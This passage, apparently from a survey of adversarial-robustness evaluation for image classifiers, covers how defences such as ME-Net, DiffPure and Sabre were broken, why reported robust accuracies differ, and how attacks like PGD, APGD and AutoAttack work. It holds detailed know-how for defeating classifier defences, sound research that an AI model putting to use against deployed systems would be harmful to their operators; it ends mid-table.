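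The clearest case is Sabre, a defence accepted in 2024 at IEEE S&P, one of the main computer security conferences. Like ME-Net, it processes the image before classifying it. Carlini, who had also worked on the break of ME-Net, says that Sabre's designers used ME-Net as a baseline without mentioning the break, and that they told him they had known about it. He considers the comparison misleading, but he objects more to their not trying the attack on Sabre, since an attack that broke one defence is likely to work on a similar one. He found gradient masking in Sabre that was very similar to ME-Net's.

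The same problem arises more directly when a new defence reuses a component of an old one. A defence that uses ME-Net's masking step also has the randomness that the original attack did not handle correctly, so its designers need to test it with the averaging attack from the start.

These papers illustrate what can happen to a broken defence, but not how often it happens. Measuring that would mean starting from a list of broken defences, collecting every paper that cited them after the break, and counting how many of the papers that relied on a defence mentioned the break.

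In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues told researchers to make sure a defence hasn't been broken before comparing against it. Yang and colleagues followed this advice in the ME-Net paper. They listed thermometer encoding at 0.0% and PixelDefend at 9.0%, and credited both figures to the re-evaluation by Athalye and colleagues.

### Matching the re-evaluation to the claim

Tramèr and colleagues kept ME-Net's threat model and obtained two trained USVT models from its designers. They first repeated the original kind of attack and got results consistent with the published ones. Then they computed the gradient under 40 random masks at every step and followed the average. Yang and colleagues had restarted the whole attack from several random points, but restarts don't help much if each step still follows the gradient for a single mask.

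| ME-Net model (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255) | Yang and colleagues | Original attack repeated | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| USVT, ordinary training | – | 35% | 15% |
| Nuclear norm, ordinary training | 40.8% | – | 13% |
| USVT, adversarial training | 51.9% | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm, adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 52.8% | – | not tested |
| Nuclear norm, adversarial training, wider network | 55.1% | – | not tested |

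Tramèr and colleagues never attacked the models that produced the two best figures, including the 55.1% that later papers repeat. They had no trained copy of those models and estimated that adversarial training with the nuclear norm would take about ten years of processor time. The 13% comes from a copy they trained themselves with ordinary training, so it isn't strictly a result for the original weights.

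This re-evaluation gives no lower figure to replace the 55.1%, but relying on that number would still be a mistake. The original attack lacked averaging for every ME-Net model, and this omission inflated the adversarially trained USVT model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. We can't subtract 18 from 55.1, because the reconstruction method and the network are different. The sensible entry is "55.1% claimed, not re-tested, closely related model fell from 50% to 32%". This is clumsier than a single number, but it shows readers how much has been tested.

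A citing paper may also help a searcher judge how much lower the figures might go. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the ordinarily trained USVT network without its masking and reconstruction, and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. They inferred that a better attack on the complete defence wouldn't bring its accuracy far below 15%. They also noticed that the defence sometimes misclassifies an image because it drew an unlucky mask, so its accuracy varies slightly between runs even without an attack.

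A lower figure can also appear in a paper that isn't a re-evaluation. In the ME-Net paper, Yang and colleagues compared adversarially trained defences and reported 12.3% accuracy for thermometer encoding under a 1,000-step attack, well below the 30% that Athalye and colleagues had measured. Yang and colleagues seem to have trained their own network, in which case the 12.3% applies to a different model and doesn't replace the 30%. But a reader who had classified the paper as "a defence that uses thermometer encoding as a baseline" would have missed the number.

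### Where corrections get lost

Citation counts don't show whether a defence has been broken, because a paper that breaks it adds to the count just as a paper that praises it does. The counts also depend a good deal on a paper's age and topic. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the most cited papers in their collection all dated from 2018 to 2021. An early paper on network intrusion detection had 426 citations, while the paper widely recognised as the first general treatment of attacks on tabular data had 115. Citation counts can support little more than a judgement of influence, which is how Morshed and colleagues used them, leaving them out of their assessment of quality.

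Breaks can also be hard to recognise. The attack on ME-Net is the fifteenth section of a paper on thirteen recent defences, none of which is named in the title or abstract, so searching those for "ME-Net" wouldn't find it. Finding it means reading the full text of the citing papers, which is tedious for a defence with hundreds of citations. Some breaks never appear in a paper. A citation index won't list a bug reported in the discussion pages of a code repository, so the search should include the original defence's repository.

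A researcher who needs a quick baseline may copy a figure from another paper's table, such as ME-Net's 55.1% in Kherchouche and colleagues, without opening the original paper, let alone the papers that cite it. Rerunning the baseline would avoid this but can introduce other errors. Carlini reports that the Sabre paper gives an attack success rate of over 70% against adversarial training on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, where the correct rate is about 11%. The error made Sabre's advantage look much larger than it was.

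Researchers sometimes misread the papers they cite for breaking a defence. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker. Later papers could cite the study as a precedent for testing a defence only in this way. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner regret not making their purpose explicit, and they ask people not to cite the study to justify that kind of test. A citation to a re-evaluation therefore doesn't prove that the citing researchers accepted its result.

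For most defences, there may be no re-evaluation to find. The one-in-ten ratio that Carlini and colleagues gave for re-evaluation papers describes the preprint server arXiv in early 2019. It doesn't mean that researchers re-tested one defence in ten, since a single re-evaluation paper may cover a dozen. But such papers tend to pick defences from the leading conferences, and a defence published somewhere less prominent may never be re-tested.

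When the search turns up no re-evaluation, the original paper may still contain a warning. Yang and colleagues' 2019 paper on ME-Net reported results for two attacks designed specially for that defence. The adversarially trained model kept 62.5% accuracy under one and 74.7% under the other, compared with 52.8% under the general-purpose attack. An attack designed for a particular defence should do better than a general-purpose one, so Tramèr and colleagues later took these results as a sign that neither was the right adaptive attack.

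### Citations after failed replications

*Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More than Replicable Ones* (Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, 2021) examined citations to papers whose experiments had been repeated in three large projects, which covered psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose results didn't replicate had more citations than those whose results did, and the difference didn't change after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

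The higher counts need some caution because a few heavily cited papers can change an average considerably. Paul von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) supports the finding about acknowledgement. It tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited the original articles also cited the replication attempt.

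These percentages don't carry over directly to adversarial robustness. When a replication fails, researchers can argue that the second experiment wasn't close enough to the first, or that one of the two samples was unlucky. They have very little room to dispute a successful attack on a defence's original weights. That might make them quicker to accept that the defence is broken once they know of the attack, but they still have to come across it.

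### Sorting by machine

Some indexes classify citations automatically. Semantic Scholar labels them as background, methods or results. In a 2019 paper, *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, Arman Cohan and colleagues described a classifier with these three categories that reached an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on their test data. (F1 combines the share of a category's citations that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right.) Another index, scite, sorts citing statements into supporting, contrasting and merely mentioning.

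Neither set of labels matches what a searcher needs to know about a defence. A table that lists ME-Net at 55.1% and one that lists it at a corrected figure would both be labelled as comparing results. Chernyak and colleagues wrote nothing that contrasts with ME-Net's claims. The problem with their citation is what it omits, which no classifier can detect from the surrounding sentence. An F1 score for these categories also doesn't show how reliably a tool would find re-evaluations, which are a small and unusual group.

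Even a classifier built to find re-evaluations would have trouble because they are so rare. Suppose 300 papers cite a defence and two of them re-evaluate it. A classifier that recognises 85% of re-evaluations and wrongly flags 5% of the other papers would raise about 15 false alarms and have a 28% chance of missing at least one of the two ($1-0.85^2\approx 0.28$). Reading 15 irrelevant papers takes an afternoon, but missing a re-evaluation could leave the wrong figure in the record. It is therefore safer to use the classifier to decide which papers to read first, and then search the full text of the rest for the defence's name.

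## Why two papers report different robustness for the same defence

The papers that cite a defence will probably give several different robustness figures for it, apparently for the same threat model. The figures usually differ because the attack configurations did. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so any setting that weakens the attack raises the reported figure, and a careless evaluation makes a defence look more robust than a careful one would.

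### One network, many figures

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is a good first example because they tested it in several ways themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked it again with several versions of PGD and with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks. All these tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

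| Attack | Who ran it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD on an undefended copy, images reused | Mądry and colleagues | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD on a second adversarially trained copy, images reused | Mądry and colleagues | 64.2% |
| One gradient step | Mądry and colleagues | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Mądry and colleagues | 50.0% |
| PGD, 30 steps, a different loss | Mądry and colleagues | 46.8% |
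| PGD, 20 steps | Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | Croce and Hein | 44.83% |
| PGD with automatic step size, 100 steps, 5 restarts | Croce and Hein | 44.56% |
| AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | 44.04% |

RobustML, a public list of defences with open code, gives this network 46%, rounded from 45.8%, while RobustBench gives 44.04%. Both figures are correct reports of measurements. Of the 1.8-point difference between the unrounded figures, about one point came from Croce and Hein using more steps and restarts, 0.3 from letting the attack choose its own step size, and 0.5 from adding the other attacks.

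That breakdown is only approximate. Croce and Hein's copy classified 87.14% of the unaltered images correctly instead of 87.3%, so the weights or the image processing may differ slightly. They also give the originally reported figure as 47.04%, which doesn't appear in Mądry and colleagues' table, although Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% in 2018. AutoAttack lowered the figure by either 1.8 or 3 points, depending on which number is taken as the original claim.

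### The budget, and the images that count

Many papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.031 instead of 8/255. Since $0.031\times 255 = 7.905$, the attacker's budget is about 1% smaller, and the model looks slightly more robust. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls by 43 points between a budget of zero and one of 8/255, an average of 5.4 points for each 1/255. If accuracy fell evenly, the missing 0.095/255 would be worth about half a point. The rounding matters more if the attacker must save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image, because 0.031 then lets each pixel value change by only seven levels instead of eight.

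A difference of half a percentage point can change a ranking. RobustBench marks seven entries in its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table as using a perturbation budget of 0.031. Four consecutive entries score 53.57%, 53.51%, 53.42% and 53.34%, and the first and last are marked.

Papers also differ in which images they count. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers call an altered image an adversarial example only if the model classified the original correctly, while others don't require this. RobustML lists the random resizing defence of Xie and colleagues at 86% accuracy on "images originally classified correctly". By that rule, the network of Mądry and colleagues would score $44.04/87.14=50.5\%$. The attack's success rate would be 49.5%, or 56.0% if every wrong label counts as a success. These numbers are consistent, but a reader who compares 50.5% with another paper's 44% will see a difference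 in robustness that isn't there.

### Steps, step size and restarts

More steps and more restarts can only help the attacker, provided the attack keeps every success. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy against an attack with 40 steps and one start. Raising the steps to 100 lowered accuracy to 91.8%, using 20 starts instead lowered it to 90.4%, and doing both lowered it to 89.3%. The extra starts had a larger effect than the extra steps here, but 20 starts of 40 steps also took eight times as much computation as one start of 100.

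According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack needs more steps when the perturbation budget is larger or the step size is smaller. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with steps of one pixel level, they expect white-box attacks to converge in under 100 or under 1,000 steps, but they cite a case where researchers needed a million. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. A reported 1,000-step attack may therefore be no stronger than a much shorter one.

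Step size is harder because neither direction is safe. Croce and Hein ran the same PGD, with 100 steps and five restarts, at three step sizes. These are four of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255:

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
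| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |

A single step of 2ε can move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other, and on most models steps this large make the attack worse. Where they help, Croce and Hein think the defence has probably made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, so something closer to a random search works better. Even with the best step size in the last row, the attack greatly overestimates the robustness of Zhang and Wang's model, whose accuracy AutoAttack brought down to 36.64%.

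### The loss function and the scale of the outputs

PGD climbs a loss, and most researchers use the cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, turns the scores into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss for the correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

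When the model is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter for an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign, but computers round. If a two-class model scores the correct class 5 higher than the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the label of any image, but it reduces the wrong class's probability to about $e^{-500}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to exactly zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD doesn't move.

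A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues had scores on roughly this scale. Croce and Hein attacked it using PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and its accuracy stayed at 78.94% at every step size they tried. The same attack reduced accuracy to about 40% when they used a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner, the difference between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class. Dividing the scores by a constant also made the cross-entropy attack far more effective. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own evaluation was nearly right. A re-tester who ran PGD with its usual loss would have published a figure about 39 points too high and might have taken it as confirmation of the original result.

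The gap is even larger for Pang and colleagues' 2020 defence. At the same step size, one of their models kept 85.73% accuracy when PGD used the cross-entropy loss and 0.54% when it used the score difference.

The score difference isn't always the better choice of loss. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, it left 45.82% accuracy, while the cross-entropy left 44.83%. Over 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, though, Croce and Hein's most reliable version of PGD left an average of 54.84% accuracy with the cross-entropy and 50.42% with the score difference. They also designed a third loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the score difference by another gap between scores so that scaling all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the loss. It left an average of 50.47%, but its worst failures were less severe.

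Attackers can also aim at a particular wrong class. Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks with attacks aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, and on one model, by Kim and Wang, accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The targeted version did better on 35 of 36 models for colour photographs, though usually not on MNIST. (Part of the gain may be due to effort, since the untargeted attack had five restarts and the targeted one had nine runs.)

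### What the attack program returns

PGD changes an image over many steps, and an image that is misclassified at step 12 may be classified correctly again by step 20. A program that returns only the last image then reports a failure even though it had found an adversarial example, which can only raise the defence's reported robustness. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack programs, reports that many existing programs return only the last image.

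Returning the image with the highest loss is better, but it can still miss a successful attack because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. In a three-class model, an image with probabilities of 0.34 for the correct class and 0.33 for each of the others has a cross-entropy of 1.08, and the model still labels it correctly. An image with 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for one wrong class has a loss of 0.80, but the model misclassifies it. An attack should therefore save any image that changes the label, whatever its loss.

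### Random defences and approximated gradients

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack on ME-Net that averaged the gradient over 40 random masks. Croce and Hein also attacked ME-Net, using models from its designers and averaging over 20 draws. They compared their results with the designers' best figures for ResNet-18. Accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% with adversarial training, and from 40.8% to 18.2% with ordinary training. If the adversarially trained model is the network behind the 52.8% claim, the 26.3% result fills one of the gaps that Tramèr and colleagues left.

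The two re-evaluations still don't agree. Tramèr and colleagues got 13% and 15% for ordinary training, lower than Croce and Hein's results, but 32% for adversarial training, higher than theirs. The two evaluations used different numbers of draws, differed in the rest of the attack, and may have tested different models. Anyone who wants a single number for ME-Net first has to decide which weights it should describe.

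Randomised defences also raise the question of what counts as a correct answer, because the model can label the same image differently each time. Croce and Hein classified each altered image five times and reported the average accuracy. An altered image that the model labels correctly 80% of the time counts as 0.8 of a correct answer in that average. But an attacker who may submit it five times has a $1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$ chance of getting at least one wrong label. Many papers don't state whether the attacker may try again, although this is part of the threat model.

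Approximated gradients matter when a component has no useful gradient of its own. RobustBench has a recent example in MeanSparse, an operator that its designers add to a finished network to make its internal features sparser. Added to the strongest network in the table, it seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operator's gradient with an approximation lowered this to 73.10%. For a second network, the figures are 71.07% without the operator, 72.08% with it, and 68.94% after the approximation. So in both cases an apparent gain of one or two points became a small loss. (The networks without the operator have faced only AutoAttack, and a better attack might lower their figures as well.)

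Carlini and colleagues suggest two tests for this kind of evaluation. If a defence depends on randomness, the evaluator fixes the random draw and checks that the attack now succeeds. If it has a component without a gradient, the evaluator adds that component to an undefended model and checks that the attack succeeds there. An attack that fails either test is faulty, so its failure against the full defence is not evidence of robustness.

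### How many test images

Attacks are expensive, so researchers often test on a sample of images. If the model's accuracy under the attack is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The 95% margin of error is largest when robust accuracy is $p=0.5$. With 1,000 test images, it is then $1.96\sqrt{0.25/1000}\approx 0.031$, or ±3.1 points. With the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, it is ±1.0 point. Many published improvements are smaller than 3.1 points.

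The margin of error applies only to a random sample. Some researchers instead use the first 1,000 test images, as two entries in RobustML do. This makes results easier to repeat, but those images may not be typical. When two papers report attacks on the same model using all 10,000 test images, sampling can't explain a difference between their results. The ±1.0 then describes only how closely the figure would match results on new photographs of the same kind.

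Two defences tested on the same sample need a different calculation, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose, out of 1,000 images, only the first defence withstands the attack on 35 and only the second on 25, and their results match on the rest. The first then leads by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{60}/1000$, or ±1.5 points. With separate samples of 1,000, the margin would have been about ±4.4 points. Readers can rarely do this calculation because few papers publish results for each image.

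A figure after a "±" may measure variation between runs rather than the margin from testing on a limited number of images. Croce and Hein give 26.3% for ME-Net, with a standard deviation of 0.85 over five runs on the same 1,000 images. The margin from using only 1,000 images is about ±2.7 percentage points.

### DiffPure

Diffusion-based purification combines most of these difficulties. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which adds random noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes. The paper reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which would have been better than the adversarial training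 of the time.

A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the whole purification process, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This gradient is exact in theory, but the computer solves both equations in finite steps, and the errors can add up.

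Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, argued that this had made the attack too weak. They used PGD with gradients computed directly through a shortened version of the purification and averaged over random draws. Accuracy fell to about 47% with one classifier and 51% with a larger one. Sampling doesn't account for a drop of 20 points or more, because the 512 images Nie and colleagues tested on give a margin of error of only about four points.

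The same year, in *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li avoided the memory problem in another way, by splitting the purification into segments and recomputing each one when they needed its gradient. They also added a loss on the intermediate images to guide the attack before the final label. Their attack, too, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than 20 points lower than earlier attacks had.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) addressed both open questions. Kassis and colleagues traced part of the remaining robustness to mistakes in how earlier evaluations had computed gradients. They also objected to judging each adversarial example by one random purification, since a real attacker could submit the image again. They proposed purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote, which they found gives some real protection.

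DiffPure's reported robustness fell because of the gradient method and the averaging, not because anyone in this dispute retrained it or changed its budget. It falls further if the attacker is allowed to resubmit. On Lee and Kim's numbers, DiffPure still helps, since an undefended classifier would keep almost no accuracy under attack. But 47% is well below the 59.53% that RobustBench lists for an adversarially trained network from 2019, and DiffPure is much slower to run.

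### Three ways to combine attacks

Most papers run several attacks and then have to summarise them. Suppose a model faces three attacks on five images:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 3 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
| 4 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
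| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 100% | 40% |

The average over attacks is 80%. The best single attack leaves 60%. Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack gives 40%, which is the only one of the three that estimates robust accuracy. The order never reverses. If $c_{ia}$ is 1 when the model labels image $i$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ images and $k$ attacks

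$$\frac1n\sum_i\min_a c_{ia}\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_i c_{ia}\;\le\;\frac{1}{nk}\sum_a\sum_i c_{ia}.$$

Averaging also makes a defence look more robust when weak attacks are included. In the example, adding a fourth attack that never succeeds would raise the average to 85% but leave the 40% unchanged.

Croce and Hein's results show the same effect on real models. Their four attacks left a k-Winners-Take-All model with accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. The average is 43.0%, the strongest single attack gives 20.44%, and counting image by image gives 18.50%. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the corresponding figures are 46.7%, 44.28% and 44.04%. The small gap between the last two figures is more usual. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the image-by-image count, although they still recommend the latter.

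DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues published in 2019, ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models. In *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019), Carlini objected that it scored each defence by its average result across the attacks instead of its result against the most effective one. He also objected that DEEPSEC computed its adversarial examples on undefended models and that some of its attack programs were incorrect. Any of these flaws would have inflated the scores, so correcting the average alone wouldn't have made the comparison reliable.

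### The same attack in different libraries

Researchers seldom write an attack from scratch. They take it from a software library, and two libraries may offer different programs under the same name. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure how much this matters. They took 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations, from six libraries and from the original researchers' code, and ran them with default settings on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. (They report 815 experiments in total, though the 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet that they itemise add up to 650.)

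AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. It wraps the model in a counter that stops the attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. This removes two of the usual sources of disagreement between papers, namely attacks that get different numbers of passes and programs that return the last image tried instead of the best one.

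Instead of fixing one budget, AttackBench looks at the curve of robust accuracy as the budget grows. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the model's accuracy under attack $a$ at budget $\varepsilon$. For every image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, and treat the result as the work of one ideal attack, $a^\star$. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which $a^\star$ brings accuracy to zero. The optimality of attack $a$ on this model is then

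$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_{a^\star}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

The term $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve if the attack never succeeds. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 pixel levels, this area is 9. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 3 and attack $a$ leaves 4.5, the optimality of $a$ is $(9-4.5)/(9-3)=0.75$. Cinà and colleagues average this score over the models and report it as a percentage. A score of 100 means only that no other attack in the collection did better on any image. None of the 102 implementations scored 100.

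APGD, Croce and Hein's attack with automatic step size, had some of the widest gaps between implementations. In ℓ1, where the budget limits the sum of all changes, the original program scored 90.9 on the CIFAR-10 models and the ART library's version scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced this mainly to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. ART's version therefore used up its 2,000 passes before trying small budgets. Five starts would have been an advantage with unlimited computing time, so the gap depends on the test's limit on passes as well as on the program.

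On ImageNet the original program did worse in ℓ∞, scoring 39.1 against 97 for the version in a library called AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy as its default loss, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio. The same choice of loss separated the figures for Atzmon and colleagues' model, but here a user would make it unknowingly by installing one package instead of the other.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the AttackBench results and describes a public ranking of attacks that adds new ones as they appear. It repeats the drop from 90.9 to 26 without mentioning that this is for ℓ1. In ℓ∞, which most CIFAR-10 claims use, the gap is real but much smaller, with the ART version scoring 77.5 and the original 97.5. These scores cover the whole range of budgets, so they can't be converted into points of robust accuracy at 8/255.

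Cinà and colleagues also count five programming errors in the attacks they ran. The original code of one attack crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every image. DeepFool, in the TorchAttacks library, can look up a class that doesn't exist, and an attack in the Foolbox library has a similar fault in its projection step. Weak default settings are harder to notice than crashes because they produce a plausible number.

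### What a paper should report

Carlini and colleagues drew up reporting rules in 2019 that cover most of these settings. They ask for the threat model, the accuracy without an attack, and every attack with its settings and an explanation of how the researchers chose them. The number of steps matters most, and researchers should check that doubling it finds no more adversarial examples. They should also try different step sizes, start from random points at least once, plot accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero, and combine attacks image by image. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the code, the trained weights and a list of the code's software dependencies. In the paper itself, they prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of similar ones.

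With that information, a reader can usually work out why two figures differ. But the rules don't specify a loss, a minimum number of test images or a standard number of steps, so two careful groups with different amounts of computing time can follow all the rules and still publish different results for the same weights.

Following the guidelines doesn't prove that an attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that the evaluation by Mądry and colleagues, which has held up well, doesn't meet every item. Croce and Hein found that some papers overestimated robustness despite attempts to follow the guidelines. The doubling test can miss a weak attack, because an attack that has stopped making progress will pass it. PGD with the cross-entropy loss would leave the model of Atzmon and colleagues at about 79% robust accuracy after either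 100 or 200 steps. Trying an attack without gradients, as the guidelines advise, would have caught the problem, because the one in AutoAttack reduced the same model's robust accuracy to 47.99%.

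## Standard attacks, and tests of whether an attack was strong enough

Two papers can disagree about a defence's robustness because one used a weaker loss or fewer restarts. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid this by running the same attack with the same settings on every defence. They thought that even careful researchers overestimated robustness because existing procedures had to be tuned for each new defence. AutoAttack combines two versions of an improved PGD called APGD, a second white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The user supplies the model, the images and the perturbation budget.

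### APGD

Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. Large steps suit the start of an attack, when it is exploring the allowed set, and small steps suit the end, when it is refining a promising image. APGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them when progress stalls. Each iteration takes a PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move, which is called momentum:

$$z_{t+1}=\Pi_B\bigl(x_t+\eta_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\bigr)$$

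$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_B\bigl(x_t+0.75\,(z_{t+1}-x_t)+0.25\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\bigr)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the current step size. Suppose a pixel value is at the bottom of its range, 8 levels below the original, and it last moved down 4 levels. The plain step would raise it by 16 levels. With momentum it rises by $0.75\times16-0.25\times4=11$ levels.

The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which come after a fraction $p_j$ of the steps:

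$$p_0=0,\qquad p_1=0.22,\qquad p_{j+1}=p_j+\max(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\;0.06)$$

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since.

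To keep its first step size, the attack must raise the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. Whenever it halves the step size, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 pixel levels, and eight halvings would reduce it to a sixteenth of a level.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the score-difference loss. In most of the exceptions, the very large step size of $2\varepsilon$ worked best, which is the sign of masked gradients described earlier.

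### The difference of logits ratio

The second version of APGD replaces the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. ("Logits" are the class scores $z_i$.) If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when it is wrong. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in both differences. The rescaled model therefore has the same loss as the original at every image, and so the same gradient. This is how DLR avoids the vanishing gradient that stopped the cross-entropy attack on Atzmon and colleagues' model.

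AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries to raise the score of a chosen wrong class $t$ above that of the correct one:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The targeted form uses a different denominator because, if the target had the third-highest score, the old denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1 however close the attack came to succeeding. The targeted form needs at least four classes.

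### The other two attacks, and the order

FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, instead of raising a loss within the budget, and succeeds if that change fits the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. FAB uses gradients of the scores, but Croce and Hein report that it also works on some models with masked gradients.

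Square Attack needs only the model's output scores. It tries up to 5,000 random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps only those that improve the loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order: APGD on the cross-entropy loss from one starting point, APGD with the targeted DLR loss, targeted FAB, and Square Attack. The two targeted attacks each try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. One success is enough to count an image against the model, so each attack needs to run only on images that the model still classifies correctly. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count 200 passes through the model per image for the first attack, 1,800 for the second, 2,727 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack. An image that withstands all four therefore requires 9,727 passes, while one misclassified under the first attack requires at most 200.

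### The 2020 study

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. Of these, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack brought 48 of the 49 below their published robust accuracy, 13 by more than ten percentage points and eight by more than thirty. The largest drop was for an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues, from a claimed 64.25% to zero.

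Four of the CIFAR-10 results, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, illustrate how much the component attacks can differ:

| Model | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
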